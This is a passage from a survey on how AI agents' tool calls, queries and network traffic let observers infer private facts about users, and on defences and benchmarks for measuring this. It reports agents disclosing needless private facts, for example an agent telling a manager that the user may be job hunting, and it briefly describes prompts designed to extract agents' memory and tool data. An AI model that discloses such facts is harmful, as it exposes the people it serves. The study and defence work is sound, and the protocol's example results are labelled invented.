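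To protect personal traits, the system estimates the user's traits from keywords and writes decoys for an invented persona who differs from the user, for example in religion or politics. The attacker's median score for work-related traits fell from 0.90 to 0.68. Scores for other traits hardly changed, going from 0.44 to 0.41 for demographics and from 0.53 to 0.50 for politics and personality, and staying at 0.46 for habits. Decoys can only interfere with what the attacker learns from the sites, and some of these scores probably came from guesses the attacker could make without seeing any sites.

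Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptPET*, put the noise inside a single prompt to a chatbot. A model on the user's machine keeps the true details, adds plausible false ones, and removes the parts of the reply that respond to the false ones. By their measure of how well the chatbot's provider could profile the user, this gave 45.3% more privacy than deleting or generalising details. They did not consider a provider that compares many prompts from one account. True details tend to recur across prompts, so unless the false ones do too, comparing prompts would help the provider tell them apart.

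### Visiting fewer sites

Jeong and colleagues also tested how many of its sites a research agent needs. A language model rated how well each report would help a reader reach their research goals.

| Share of sites | Report quality | Purpose recovered | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.55 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 8.60 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 8.54 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
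| 2% | 7.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

When the agent visited a tenth as many sites, or about seven per request, the reports' quality ratings were unchanged and the attacker recovered the request's purpose no better than with one decoy. Visiting fewer sites therefore gives the same protection while reducing the agent's work, whereas a decoy doubles it. The main doubt is whether the quality ratings are reliable, because a model rating a fluent report may not detect that an important fact is missing, or that a claim rests on one site when it could have rested on five.

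Which sites the agent still visits also matters, because one visit to a specialist clinic's website can reveal more than 20 visits to general news sites do. Jeong and colleagues suggest using large general sources such as Wikipedia, StackExchange and Reddit, or the model's own knowledge, wherever these are good enough. For a Wikipedia lookup, an internet provider would see only "wikipedia.org". Wikipedia's operator, however, would learn more about the user, because it would see every article the agent opened, including those that replaced visits to other sites.

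### Fetching a fixed set and choosing locally

A website learns from an agent's choice of links because the agent requests only the pages it wants. Liang and colleagues designed a defence called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR) that removes most of this connection:

1. When the agent opens a page, the software downloads everything the page links to, whatever the user asked, and stores it on the user's machine.
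2. The agent follows links within the stored copies, so its choices produce no requests.
3. If it needs something that isn't stored, the software fetches it together with randomly chosen pages, in random order.

Against SNOOP, the staged attack on link choices, SOR reduced the concept F1 score for StackExchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39, and the F1 score for facts about the user in the iKAT dialogues from 0.80 to 0.39. On StackExchange, the defence worked mainly by lowering precision, which fell from 0.87 to 0.29, while recall fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. The attacker's reconstruction still contained nearly all the true concepts, but about seven in ten of the concepts in it were false.

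This is useful protection against an observer who knows nothing else about the user, but an observer with other information might be able to discard many of the false concepts. Repeated visits could also weaken the third step, because the pages a user really needs are likely to come from the same few subjects while the random ones change. A score of 0.39 is still three times the 0.13 that SNOOP got without any choices as input, although Liang and colleagues ran that comparison with only one of the agents.

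With SOR, page fetches rose from 6.5 to 27.9 per StackExchange question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per dialogue turn. The number of tokens the model processed rose by 10% to 30%, and its running time by about 30%. The real number of downloads could be higher. The 6.5 fetches equal the average number of probes SNOOP needed per question, so the count seems to cover only the attacker's pages. Those have a handful of links each, while an ordinary news page may have hundreds. SOR also doesn't hide the words in a search query, which the search engine still has to read.

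### Local copies and private retrieval

An agent with a copy of an entire collection can search it without sending any queries. Observers learn only that the user downloaded the collection and how often the software updates it. *A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2025) describes this as the trivial solution to private retrieval, in which the download grows in proportion to the database. Downloading everything is practical for an encyclopedia or a set of legal texts but not for the whole web, and a stored copy can't supply today's fares or book a flight.

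Private information retrieval (PIR) aims to give the same privacy without the full download for each query. In the version that is easiest to follow, two servers hold the same records, and the user wants record j. The user's software picks a random subset of the records and asks the first server to combine them with XOR, an operation in which anything combined with itself cancels out. It asks the second server to combine the same subset, but with record j added if it was missing or removed if it was present. When the software combines the two replies, every record except j cancels out. Each server receives only a random subset, so neither can tell which record the user wants unless they compare requests.

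With one server, perfect privacy requires as much communication as downloading the whole database, so practical systems settle for encryption that nobody is known to be able to break. The software sends one encrypted number bᵢ for each record xᵢ. The number is 1 for record j and 0 for all others. Homomorphic encryption allows the server to calculate with these numbers without reading them, so it can multiply each record by its number and add up the results:

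Σ Enc(bᵢ) · xᵢ = Enc(xⱼ)

Only the user's software can decrypt the answer. The server has to include every record in the sum, because leaving one out would show that the user did not want it. A private search can therefore take the server as much work as reading its entire collection.

An agent usually has to search for the record it needs, so the search must be private too. Most systems represent each text as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and look for the vectors closest to the query's. Tiptoe, a private web search system, encrypts the query vector, and the server compares the encrypted vector with the whole collection. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) rates Tiptoe as the most private of the schemes it compares, but with very high computation per query. Panther and PACMANN are later single-server systems. The figures below for Tiptoe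 and Panther come from *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026), and those for PACMANN come from *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Size of collection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe | 360 million pages | 45 servers; 2.7 seconds and 57 MiB per search |
| Panther | 10 million vectors | 18 seconds and 284 MB per search |
| PACMANN | 100 million vectors | 59.6 GB download per user at the start; 399 MB more after each search |

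Agents in Duan and colleagues' traces made an average of 17 calls per task. If every call were a search, running them privately would take about 46 seconds per task with Tiptoe and about five minutes with Panther.

The newest systems are much faster. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary keyword search, which needs fewer steps than a search by meaning. The server prepares a table listing the best documents for each word. The user's software calculates which rows it needs and fetches them by PIR, which hides the search words from the server. It then privately fetches the vectors of the documents in those rows and ranks the documents on the user's machine. *PILLAR* fixes the number and size of the messages in advance, so they reveal nothing about the query either.

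On MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search, the fastest version of PILLAR took 0.098 seconds per search and the fastest version of PACMANN took 0.293. A slower version found better documents. But PILLAR uses a form of PIR in which the server first sends the entire collection to the user's software, which prepares some private data from it. The search times evidently exclude this step. If the collection is small, the user could keep the copy and search it directly.

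Hua and colleagues consider a different case, in which a company sells access to its documents but doesn't want to hand over the collection. The user's software sends a short, deliberately noisy code for the query. The company uses the code to pick 500 to 3,000 candidates, scores them against an encrypted version of the exact query, and lets the user open a few without the company learning which ones. With 2.68 million passages and a very fast connection, the method added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time an AI system took to find documents and write a short answer.

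The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that any code the company receives is almost as likely to come from one query as from a similar one. The probabilities may differ by a factor of at most eᵋ, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. One setting that Hua and colleagues tested, ε = 16, allows a factor of nearly nine million. The guarantee rules out very little at that setting, and the better evidence of protection is that the noise made attacks that tried to reconstruct queries substantially less successful. The guarantee also covers only similar queries, so the company can still tell a question about cancer from one about tax. Hiding the topic as well would again require calculations over the whole collection.

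Private retrieval needs a server that supports it, which an agent's user can't arrange alone. For this reason, *CYCLOSA* (2018), a system for people who want to keep using their usual search engine, sets cryptographic methods aside. The agent must also fetch the content it finds, which *PIR-RAG* (2025) describes as an unavoidable and resource-intensive last step. If the agent searches privately but then opens the results on ordinary websites, it reveals much of what the private search hid.

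### Filtering and rewording queries

When a search provider has to read the query, the remaining defence is to change the query's content. The simplest method is to filter out names, but this doesn't hide the topic. In an example from Yang and colleagues, someone mentions their age, town and recent diagnosis of depression, and asks for a nearby therapist. A filter for personal identifiers hides the age and town but leaves the diagnosis, and even without the word "depression", the request for a therapist would suggest a mental health problem. From real chatbot prompts without identifiers, a profiling model still recovered an average of 1.93 advertising audience categories per prompt. Tool queries are usually shorter than prompts and would probably yield fewer.

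Gurung and colleagues trained a research agent to write less revealing queries, using a method they call Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent earns rewards for searching in the right place and choosing the right document, and loses some when its web queries reveal private facts. To calculate the penalty, a small model estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks. For each new batch of queries w, added to the recent ones to give the set W, there are two costs:

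direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of a direct term and a mosaic term. Suppose the new batch of queries has a 20% probability of leaking sensitive information on its own, the earlier queries have 40%, and all of them together have 90%. The direct term is zero and the mosaic term is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4. The agent thus learns to avoid queries that leak information when combined with earlier ones, even if they look harmless alone.

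| Version of Qwen3-4B | Leakage | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained only to research better | 51.8% | 59.3% |
| PA-DR | 6.5% | 58.1% |
| PA-DR with privacy prompt | 5.1% | 57.4% |
| PA-DR with every named entity removed | 1.1% | 52.6% |

PA-DR kept all but 1.2 percentage points of the improvement in research. The agent's web queries increased from 3.8 to 5.1 per task, so the drop in leakage must come from better wording rather than fewer searches. If each query had kept its old chance of leaking, leakage would have risen to about 43%. The share of queries that named the company fell from 43% to 17%, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17% to 5%.

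Deleting every named entity as well almost eliminated the measured leakage but lowered accuracy by another 5.5 points, because many searches find nothing without a name. A milder filter that deletes only entities the agent has seen in private documents also reduced leakage.

StepFun 3.5 Flash labelled the examples for the privacy penalty and also judged the results, so the agent might have learned to avoid only the leaks this model detects. To check, Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge on 100 of the tasks. StepFun found leaks in 38.3% of these tasks before training and 7.3% after PA-DR, a reduction of 81%. Claude found leaks in more of them, 52.0% before and 14.3% after, but the reduction was still 73%.

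The penalty covers private facts but not the agent's purpose, so a search provider may still be able to tell which questions a company is researching. Gurung and colleagues tested PA-DR with only one agent design, models of at most 7 billion parameters, and documents from three fictional companies.

### Padding, batching and steady traffic

An eavesdropper on encrypted traffic can measure the packets' sizes and the gaps between them but can't read the wording, so the defences change the packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against Whisper Leak, their attack that recognises a conversation's topic. Padding adds text of random length to each piece of a reply. Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves fewer sizes and gaps to measure. Packet injection adds fake packets at random moments.

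| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These results are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because the defences worked less well on it. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most other models they tested. Injection reduced the score from packet sizes by 17 to 18 points for two models but had no effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Padding leaves the timing unchanged, and over a long reply the random additions average out, so the total size still roughly indicates the reply's length.

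A drop of four or five points in the attack's score can mean many more false alarms. Without any defence, the attack scored 93.4% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini in the main test. For that model, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an attacker trying to catch a tenth of the targets, with 10,000 other conversations for each target, would be right in only 2.3% of its alarms. For the models on which the attack scored above 98%, they projected no false alarms. Neither projection is precise, but the comparison supports their view that padding probably makes the current attack impractical.

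Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, introduced random padding in March 2024 after an earlier attack inferred token lengths from packet sizes. After McDonald and Bar Or warned 28 providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined, and others never replied.

Padding and batching are designed to counter attacks on packet sizes, as Zhang and colleagues note in their AgentPrint study. The AgentPrint attack uses the pauses and bursts of a whole conversation, most of which remain when each packet gets a little longer. NetEcho, a study by a separate group also cited as Zhang and colleagues, examined the defences in seven widely used deployments and found them ineffective in practice. A test of agent teams by Pouryousef and colleagues showed that even making all messages the same length would not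 be enough.

A thorough defence is to send data at a constant rate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes a gateway that does this for household devices by holding data back when there is too much and adding dummy data when there is too little. An observer then can't use timing or size to learn what the devices are doing. This wastes a lot of bandwidth if an agent works in bursts. A connection kept at 10 megabits per second carries 108 GB a day even if the agent is idle, and a lower rate would make web pages load slowly.

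A variant with lower overhead adds bursts of dummy traffic at random times, so an observer can't be sure which bursts are real. McDonald and Bar Or describe another option, NetShaper, which uses differential privacy. It adjusts the size and timing of traffic in regular intervals so that similar streams of data look nearly the same from outside, and its operator can choose how much bandwidth to use for privacy. The privacy guarantee weakens as an observer collects more intervals, which matters for agents that run for hours. NetShaper also leaves the destination visible.

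Delaying replies can protect a model's shared cache from customers who probe it. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent such probing, but the model would have to repeat work it could otherwise reuse. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying replies only to requests that look like probes. Each of these replies takes about as long as one for a request that finds nothing in the cache, plus a safety margin and a small random delay, so a fast reply no longer reveals what the cache contains. For ordinary requests, the check adds only a small, fixed delay.

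### Relays

A relay passes on an agent's traffic so that the internet provider no longer sees which sites the agent visits. Jeong and colleagues conclude that network-level protections of this kind, such as VPNs and anonymity systems, are the only robust safeguard against their attack. However, a VPN company can see the sites it hides from the internet provider, and they list VPN providers among the observers who could carry out the attack.

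Tor avoids this because none of its three relays knows both the user and the website. An eavesdropper near the user can still try website fingerprinting, but nobody has measured how well this works on a research agent that opens dozens of pages in a few minutes. The overlapping traffic should make single pages harder to recognise, but because the pages are related, an attacker could succeed by recognising only a few of them.

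Relays hide the user's IP address, but the search engine still receives the query and the website can still record which links the agent follows. If the agent doesn't log in and changes its route between tasks, it is harder for them to link those tasks to one person. That would have helped AOL's customers, whose searches were most revealing when read together. A company whose agent uses a paid search service doesn't get this benefit, because its account identifies it with every query.

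### Defences and observers

The table shows what each defence can do alone, though some work well together, such as PA-DR with a name filter, or a relay with padding. "Partly" means the defence reduces what the observer can infer, and "untested" means it should help in principle but the studies above did not measure it. The table omits observers who read the agent's own logs, because what they see depends on whether the software writes its log before or after the defence acts.

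| Defence | Network operator | Visited website | Search or tool provider | Gateway | Customer sharing the model's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy requests | Partly | Untested | Partly, if decoys look real | Untested | No |
| Fewer sites | Partly | Not for sites still visited | No | Untested | No |
| Fixed set, local choice | Untested | Partly | No, search words stay readable | Untested | No |
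| Local copy | Yes, for what it contains | Yes, for what it contains | Yes, for what it contains | Yes, for what it contains | No |
| Private retrieval | No, the server stays visible | No, if the agent opens results there | Yes, except when and how often | Yes, except when and how often | No |
| PA-DR and name filters | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Padding and batching | Partly | No | No | No | No |
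| Constant-rate traffic | Hides timing and size, not destination | No | No | No | No |
| VPN or Tor | Mostly | Hides the address only | Hides the address, unless the agent logs in | No | No |
| Delayed replies to probing | No | No | No | No | Yes |

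## Whether agent evaluations should measure inference

If a test only searches an agent's outgoing text for names, a filter that deletes names gets a perfect score. The filter leaves most other clues in place, so an observer may still work out what the user wanted to hide. Developers choose defences partly by their test scores, so what the tests count as a leak affects which defences they choose.

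Most of the eight privacy tests compared below check whether a piece of text contains a known secret. They differ mainly in which text they check, and only one focuses on conclusions that require several tool calls.

### What existing tests count as a leak

Several tests examine what an agent sends. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the record of an almost finished task and had them write the last step, such as an email. A language model then judged whether a reader could infer any of the listed private facts from it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site and checked the text of every action. In one task, an agent read a work chat and then had to approve a code change with a short comment. It approved the change, but its comment mentioned that a colleague would soon be away.

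*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records which private facts each tool needs and treats any other private facts in the tool's parameters as leaks. *SPILLage* (Roh and colleagues) counts leaks through clicks and scrolling as well as typed text.

Other tests examine what happens inside the system. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts private data that an agent takes in unnecessarily, even if the agent never passes it on. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examines the messages that agents in a team send each other. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts designed to make agents reveal their memory, retrieved documents or tool data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOP-Bench, in which an agent can reach a sensitive conclusion only by combining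 results from several tools.

| Test | What counts as a leak | Where it looks | Combines several calls? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens | A listed private fact that a reader could infer | Final action | No | With a privacy prompt, GPT-4 leaked in 25.7% of 493 cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.7% |
| AgentDAM | An irrelevant private fact, exact or reworded | Text of each action | No | Leaks in 10% to 46% of 246 tasks, or 6% to 18% with a privacy prompt |
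| SPILLage | An irrelevant fact, stated or implied | Each typed entry, click and scroll | No | 507 leaks by typing and 950 by behaviour for one agent on Amazon |
| PrivacyPeek | Private data the task does not need | Tool results | Only in a follow-up question | Unneeded data in 7% to 52% of 1,182 cases |
| ToolPrivacyBench | A fact sent to a tool that does not need it | Parameters of each call | No | Task success of 92 to 98 out of 100, with an over-disclosure index of 19 to 28 |
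| AgentLeak | A fact outside a short allowed list, exact or reworded | Final answers, messages between agents, shared memory | No | Leaks in 68.8% of runs through messages and 27.2% through final answers |
| Observable Channels | Private data that an attacker recovers | Answers, tool parameters and tool results | Adds up what 30 attempts recover | Leaks in every trial for memory and in 27% to 100% for tool parameters |
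| TOP-Bench | A sensitive conclusion, stated or clearly implied | Final answer | Yes, two to five results | Leaks in 88.6% of cases, with 98.0% of tasks completed |

These rates can't be ranked. An agent that reads a patient's whole record and then reports one blood value does badly by PrivacyPeek's standard and perfectly by AgentDAM's. The 68.8% in AgentLeak reflects a strict rule about what agents in the same system may tell each other. In a typical scenario, the agents have access to 29 private facts and may share three of them.

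PrivacyTrace and MosaicLeaks, the benchmarks of profile inference and company secrets described earlier, put an attacker in the position of a tool provider or gateway, show it a whole sequence of ordinary calls and have it guess a secret. None of the eight tests does all of this.

The judges in PrivacyLens and SPILLage assess whether someone could infer a secret, but they already have the secret when they decide. This makes a clue look stronger than it is. A request for an aisle seat seems to point to pregnancy if the judge has been told that the traveller is pregnant, but an observer without this information would be unlikely to infer it. Even a hint about what to look for can help an observer. In MosaicLeaks, the observer uncovered more secrets when it had the right questions.

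### Typed text and behaviour in SPILLage

Roh and colleagues gave two agents, each running on three models, 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each prompt mixed facts the task required with facts it didn't. To buy glucose test strips, for example, an agent needs to know about the user's diabetes but not about their divorce. The researchers counted a leak as stated if the irrelevant fact appeared in the text the agent typed or in the label of anything it clicked, and as implied if someone could infer the fact.

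The table shows the number of leaks for the agent Browser-Use running on GPT-4o, over 90 tasks on each site.

| Site and type of leak | Typed text | Clicks, filters and scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, stated | 182 | 905 |
| Amazon, implied | 325 | 45 |
| eBay, stated | 58 | 28 |
| eBay, implied | 62 | 58 |

The study's main finding, that behaviour reveals five times as much as typed text, comes from the first row. For implied facts on Amazon, typing leaks seven times as much as behaviour. When both types of fact are combined, behaviour causes slightly less than twice as many leaks as text on Amazon, but fewer than text on eBay. The other agent, AutoGen, revealed irrelevant facts 342 times through behaviour and 46 times through text on eBay, so the balance depends on the software as well as the site.

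In most of the 905 leaks, a call states the secret, so finding it requires no inference. If an agent clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced", for example, a checker that reads the labels of clicked links would find the secret. A test limited to typed text misses leaks through clicks. But no search for the secret's wording would find the 370 implied leaks on Amazon.

The counts don't show how many secrets Amazon could learn. An agent that clicks ten products with the same revealing label adds ten to the total, and some of the irrelevant facts are harmless, such as a preference for Bluetooth. The judge also sees the agent's stated next goal, which a website doesn't, so it may overestimate what one click reveals. Because it scores each action separately, it may also miss what a series of clicks would reveal together.

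Roh and colleagues also found that protecting privacy didn't have to make the agent less useful. Removing the irrelevant facts from the prompts before the agent started raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. But in a small test with 13 personas, merely telling the agent not to use irrelevant information increased leaks per 100 actions from 59 to 86.

### Conclusions from several results in TOP-Bench

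Qiao and colleagues explain TOP-Bench with an example in which an agent prepares a weekly expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, the calendar has a matching lunch with Jason M., the contacts list identifies Jason as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history contains "non-compete validity". The agent concludes that the user may be looking for another job and writes this in the report.

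Each TOP-Bench case has a sensitive conclusion that can be drawn from two or more tool results together but not from any single one. To build a case, the researchers start with the conclusion and split it into two to five clues. They place each clue in a tool result that also contains something the task requires, so the agent can't avoid the clues by skipping a tool. The agent chooses from six tools, receives the stored results for those it chose, and writes its answer.

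Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the secret in 88.6% of them. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the secret was spread over two results to 93.4% with five. Qiao and colleagues combine task completion C and leakage L into one score:

H = 2C(1 − L) / (C + 1 − L)

With C = 0.98 and L = 0.886, H is 0.204. H would be zero for a model that refused every task, even though it would leak nothing, and for a model that completed every task but always leaked.

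One pair of answers shows that the leak was avoidable. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received the same tool results when checking whether an anonymised record matched an identity check. GPT-5.4 reported a match. Qwen3-32B also explained that a code in the record referred to custody and a court outcome, which the task did not require.

The 88.6% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because every case contains a complete set of clues. It also measures what the agent writes to the user or a colleague, not what its calls reveal. In the expense example, the bank would learn only that an agent had requested a statement. But the three conditions would also work for testing traces. A tester could check that no single call reveals the secret, then measure how well an observer can infer it from all the calls together.

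### The case for measuring inference

Simple text checks miss many leaks even when the secret is merely reworded. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' validation data, searching for planted markers found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for items such as card numbers and diagnostic codes raised this to 18%, and adding a language model raised it to 93%. Huang and colleagues' study of observable channels found a smaller gap. They examined 200 outputs by hand and found private information in 100, of which exact matching missed 12. The gap depends on the kind of secret, since a diagnosis is easier to paraphrase than a card number.

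A language model that recognises paraphrases would still miss some leaks. In the invented trace of the software engineer, none of the six calls contains a reworded version of "I am going to resign", so a checker that examines each call for that statement would pass them all.

Scoring only stated secrets also rewards changes that do little to prevent inference. In the InferPriv study of messages written by assistants, deleting the name of a sensitive trait from an assistant's notes barely changed how often a second model could guess the trait. A verbatim test could have counted that deletion as a success. If developers train agents against such a test, the agents may learn to replace "high blood pressure" with "low sodium, no added salt" and reveal almost as much.

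European data-protection law can also treat data as sensitive when it reveals a sensitive fact only by inference. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which an authority published declarations of private interests online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing data that could indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows only under specific exceptions.

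By the same reasoning, a search for halal restaurants linked to a named account might count as data about religion. But the ruling concerned publication by a public authority and did not settle how reliable a deduction must be. A clue that is right one time in 50 is weaker evidence than a spouse's name. To find out how its agent's traces compare, a company would have to measure how often an observer's deductions from them are right, which a verbatim test doesn't measure.

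### Needed and needless disclosure

One objection to measuring inference is that every useful query reveals something. An agent can't order insulin from a pharmacy without revealing that someone probably has diabetes. A test that penalised all inference would favour agents that don't do their work.

Contextual integrity, a privacy theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a way to separate the two. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, not on how sensitive the information is. Shao and colleagues describe each flow by five elements: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it passes. Changing any one of them can change whether the flow is appropriate. In their example, an agent helping John write to his manager shouldn't mention that John is talking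 to other companies if it found this in his calendar, but mentioning it could be acceptable if the information came from a meeting that the manager attended.

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into tables of facts and tools. The rows below come from their example of a clinic visit.

| Fact | Registration | Payment | Prescription | Notification | Handover to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Needed | No | Needed | No | No |
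| Phone number | Needed | No | No | Needed | No |
| Last digits of card | No | Needed | No | No | No |

An agent over-discloses when it sends a fact to a tool that doesn't need it. For each fact and call, over-disclosure is D(1 − A), where D is 1 if the fact appears in the call and 0 if it doesn't, and A is 1 if the tool needs the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The nine agents tested completed nearly all the work but often copied too much into free text. They put private facts into support tickets at 51% of the points where the rules forbade it, and into handover notes at 35%.

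This formula works for stated facts, but inference needs an additional step. A necessary query can let a provider infer something that it has no need to know, and no single word in the query may be responsible. The fairest comparison is with the least revealing trace that still completes the task:

needless leakage = observer's success with the agent's trace − observer's success with the minimal trace

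For the insulin order, both traces reveal diabetes, so the difference is close to zero. If the agent also tells the pharmacy about the user's divorce, the difference for marital status is large.

*PrivacyPeek* provides a procedure for deciding what belongs in a minimal trace. Before testing any model, Zhang and colleagues asked of each item of data whether the task could be completed correctly without it. They excluded items useful only as confirmation or background, and allowed a task to have several equally good minimal paths. They recommend that in a real company the process owner set these limits with a privacy reviewer or other expert, and that people review ambiguous items.

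People will disagree about some of these limits. In AgentLeak, pairs of experts rated which facts an agent needed, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. That is high enough to compare agents, but people could still dispute individual cases.

The conditions on an information flow also matter after the call. A flight-search company needs to see a query to answer it, but it doesn't need to combine a year of queries into a health profile. The minimal trace for a single task can't show the effect of combining queries across tasks, so a test should score linked traces separately if the observer can link them.

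### Scores that depend on the attacker

A second objection is that an inference score depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. In MosaicLeaks, the leakage score rose on the same tasks when a stronger model was used as observer and judge. An agent could therefore appear to leak more when only the attacker had improved.

Verbatim tests have the same weakness, though it is less visible. AgentLeak's detectors found between 8% and 93% of leaks, depending on the method. Language-model judges also make mistakes. In TOP-Bench, human reviewers agreed with the judge on completion and leakage in about 90% of the cases they reviewed.

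Testers should use the same attacker for every agent they compare, and store the traces. If a stronger attacker becomes available, they can run it on the old traces and update all the scores without rerunning any agent. Each score is a lower limit on what the observer could learn, so a low score doesn't prove that a trace is safe.

Testing with several attackers is better than testing with one, especially if they work differently. The four language models that Duan and colleagues used on PrivacyTrace had similar scores, but all four read traces as text, so they might all miss patterns in the number and order of calls that a trained classifier could find.

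### Synthetic users and the cost of testing

Nearly all these tests use invented people, because researchers can't easily collect private facts together with real traces. Using invented people can inflate scores, because an attacker may be recognising the stereotypes a language model used to invent, for example, a diabetic user. Duan and colleagues matched their invented users to population statistics, but point out that matching does not guarantee realistic behaviour. They suggest testing with real people who have agreed to take part.

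Invented users with diabetes might also tend to be older than other invented users, so an attacker could guess diabetes from signs of age. The tester can easily fix this part of the problem by creating two versions of each user that differ only in the secret, so that age no longer helps the attacker.

This doesn't help if the diabetic version behaves like a stereotype of a diabetic. To reduce this risk, a tester can use one company's model to write the tasks and another company's model as the attacker. The tester can also train a classifier on users invented by one model and test it on users invented by another. A small set of tasks from consenting people would then show how far off the synthetic scores are. Even inflated scores can be useful for comparing two versions of an agent if both versions' scores are inflated about equally.

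The attack cost Duan and colleagues only about 27 cents per trace, even with the most expensive model. Running agents usually takes more work than attacking their traces afterwards. Roh and colleagues needed about 100,000 model calls for 1,080 runs, or more than 90 per run, while a language model can attack a stored trace in one call.

The larger costs are control runs, which double the number of tasks, and the people who decide what each recipient needs. AgentLeak used two experts for each of its four subject areas. A developer could limit these costs by starting with a few common tasks and the two or three observers that receive the most data.

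### A protocol for testing inference

A workable test needs six things:

1. **A named observer.** The report should list the fields that this observer sees and whether it can link traces. The same agent may reveal little to a flight-search company and a great deal to a gateway.
2. **Runs without the secret.** Each task runs twice for the same user, once with the secret and once without. Huang and colleagues used a similar control for their extraction attacks. When they removed the wording that prompted agents to reveal data, leaks through tool parameters fell from between 27% and 100% to under 3%, so ordinary work had not caused them.
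3. **A prior guess.** An attacker without the trace, but with knowledge of how common each answer is, sets the baseline. In an average of 13% of all *PrivacyPeek* cases, Zhang and colleagues found no unneeded data in the tool results, but the agent still gave the private fact in answer to a follow-up question. Some of those answers could have been guesses.
4. **Two kinds of attacker.** A language model can interpret wording, and a trained classifier can learn patterns in metadata. Neither should know the secret, and the classifier should learn from different users.
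5. **Removal of one signal at a time.** The attackers repeat their guesses without parameters, then without order, timing or another signal.
6. **Task success.** The test should compare the agent with a minimal trace and report how often each completes the task. In *PrivacyPeek*, the agents that completed more tasks also tended to take in more unneeded data, so a low leakage rate alone may only show that an agent does little.

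The following results are invented. A developer tests a travel agent on each of 300 simulated users twice, once with type 1 diabetes and once without, for 600 runs in total. The agent books a flight and a hotel. The hotel needs to know that the guest wants a fridge, but the flight-search company doesn't need to know anything about the diabetes. This company is the observer, and it sees only the calls to its own server. The table shows how often each attacker correctly decides whether the user has diabetes.

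| What the company sees | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prior guess) | 50% | 50% |
| All calls to its server | 68% | 74% |
| All except parameters | 64% | 51% |
| All except number and order of calls | 60% | 73% |
| All except times and sizes | 67% | 74% |

With 600 runs, each result is uncertain by up to about four percentage points. The language model beats the prior guess by 24 points, but nearly all of that advantage disappears without the parameters. Testing with the language model alone would therefore suggest that the metadata is harmless. But the classifier is still right 64% of the time without parameters, perhaps because the agent makes extra searches for shorter journeys when the user has diabetes.

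Times and sizes may contain information even though removing them makes no measurable difference. More searches take longer, so timing and the number of calls may reveal the same thing, and an attacker who loses one can use the other. Pouryousef and colleagues found such an overlap between timing and packet sizes in encrypted traffic. The developer should therefore also test each signal alone.

Next, the developer compares the original agent with two changed versions. One has a filter that deletes medical terms, and the other sends the flight-search company only what the minimal trace contains.

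| Version of the agent | Runs with a verbatim leak | Best attacker right | Trips booked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 74% | 91% |
| Medical terms deleted | 0% | 72% | 91% |
| Minimal flight queries | 0% | 56% | 90% |

A verbatim test would rate the filtered and minimal queries as equally good. However, the attacker can recognise diabetes from the filtered queries almost as well as from the original ones, while the minimal queries remove 18 of the attacker's 24 points of advantage. The agent books nearly as many trips correctly without the extra details, so those 18 points were unnecessary. The remaining six reflect what the search requires, such as a real preference for short flights.

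The 74% accuracy comes from a test in which half the users have diabetes, and it would be misleading to apply it to real customers. The language model would score 74% on that test if it answered "diabetes" for 70% of users who have it and 22% of those who don't. If one real customer in 200 has type 1 diabetes, that answer would raise the probability that a customer has it from 0.5% to 1.6%, so the company would be wrong about more than 98% of the people it flagged.

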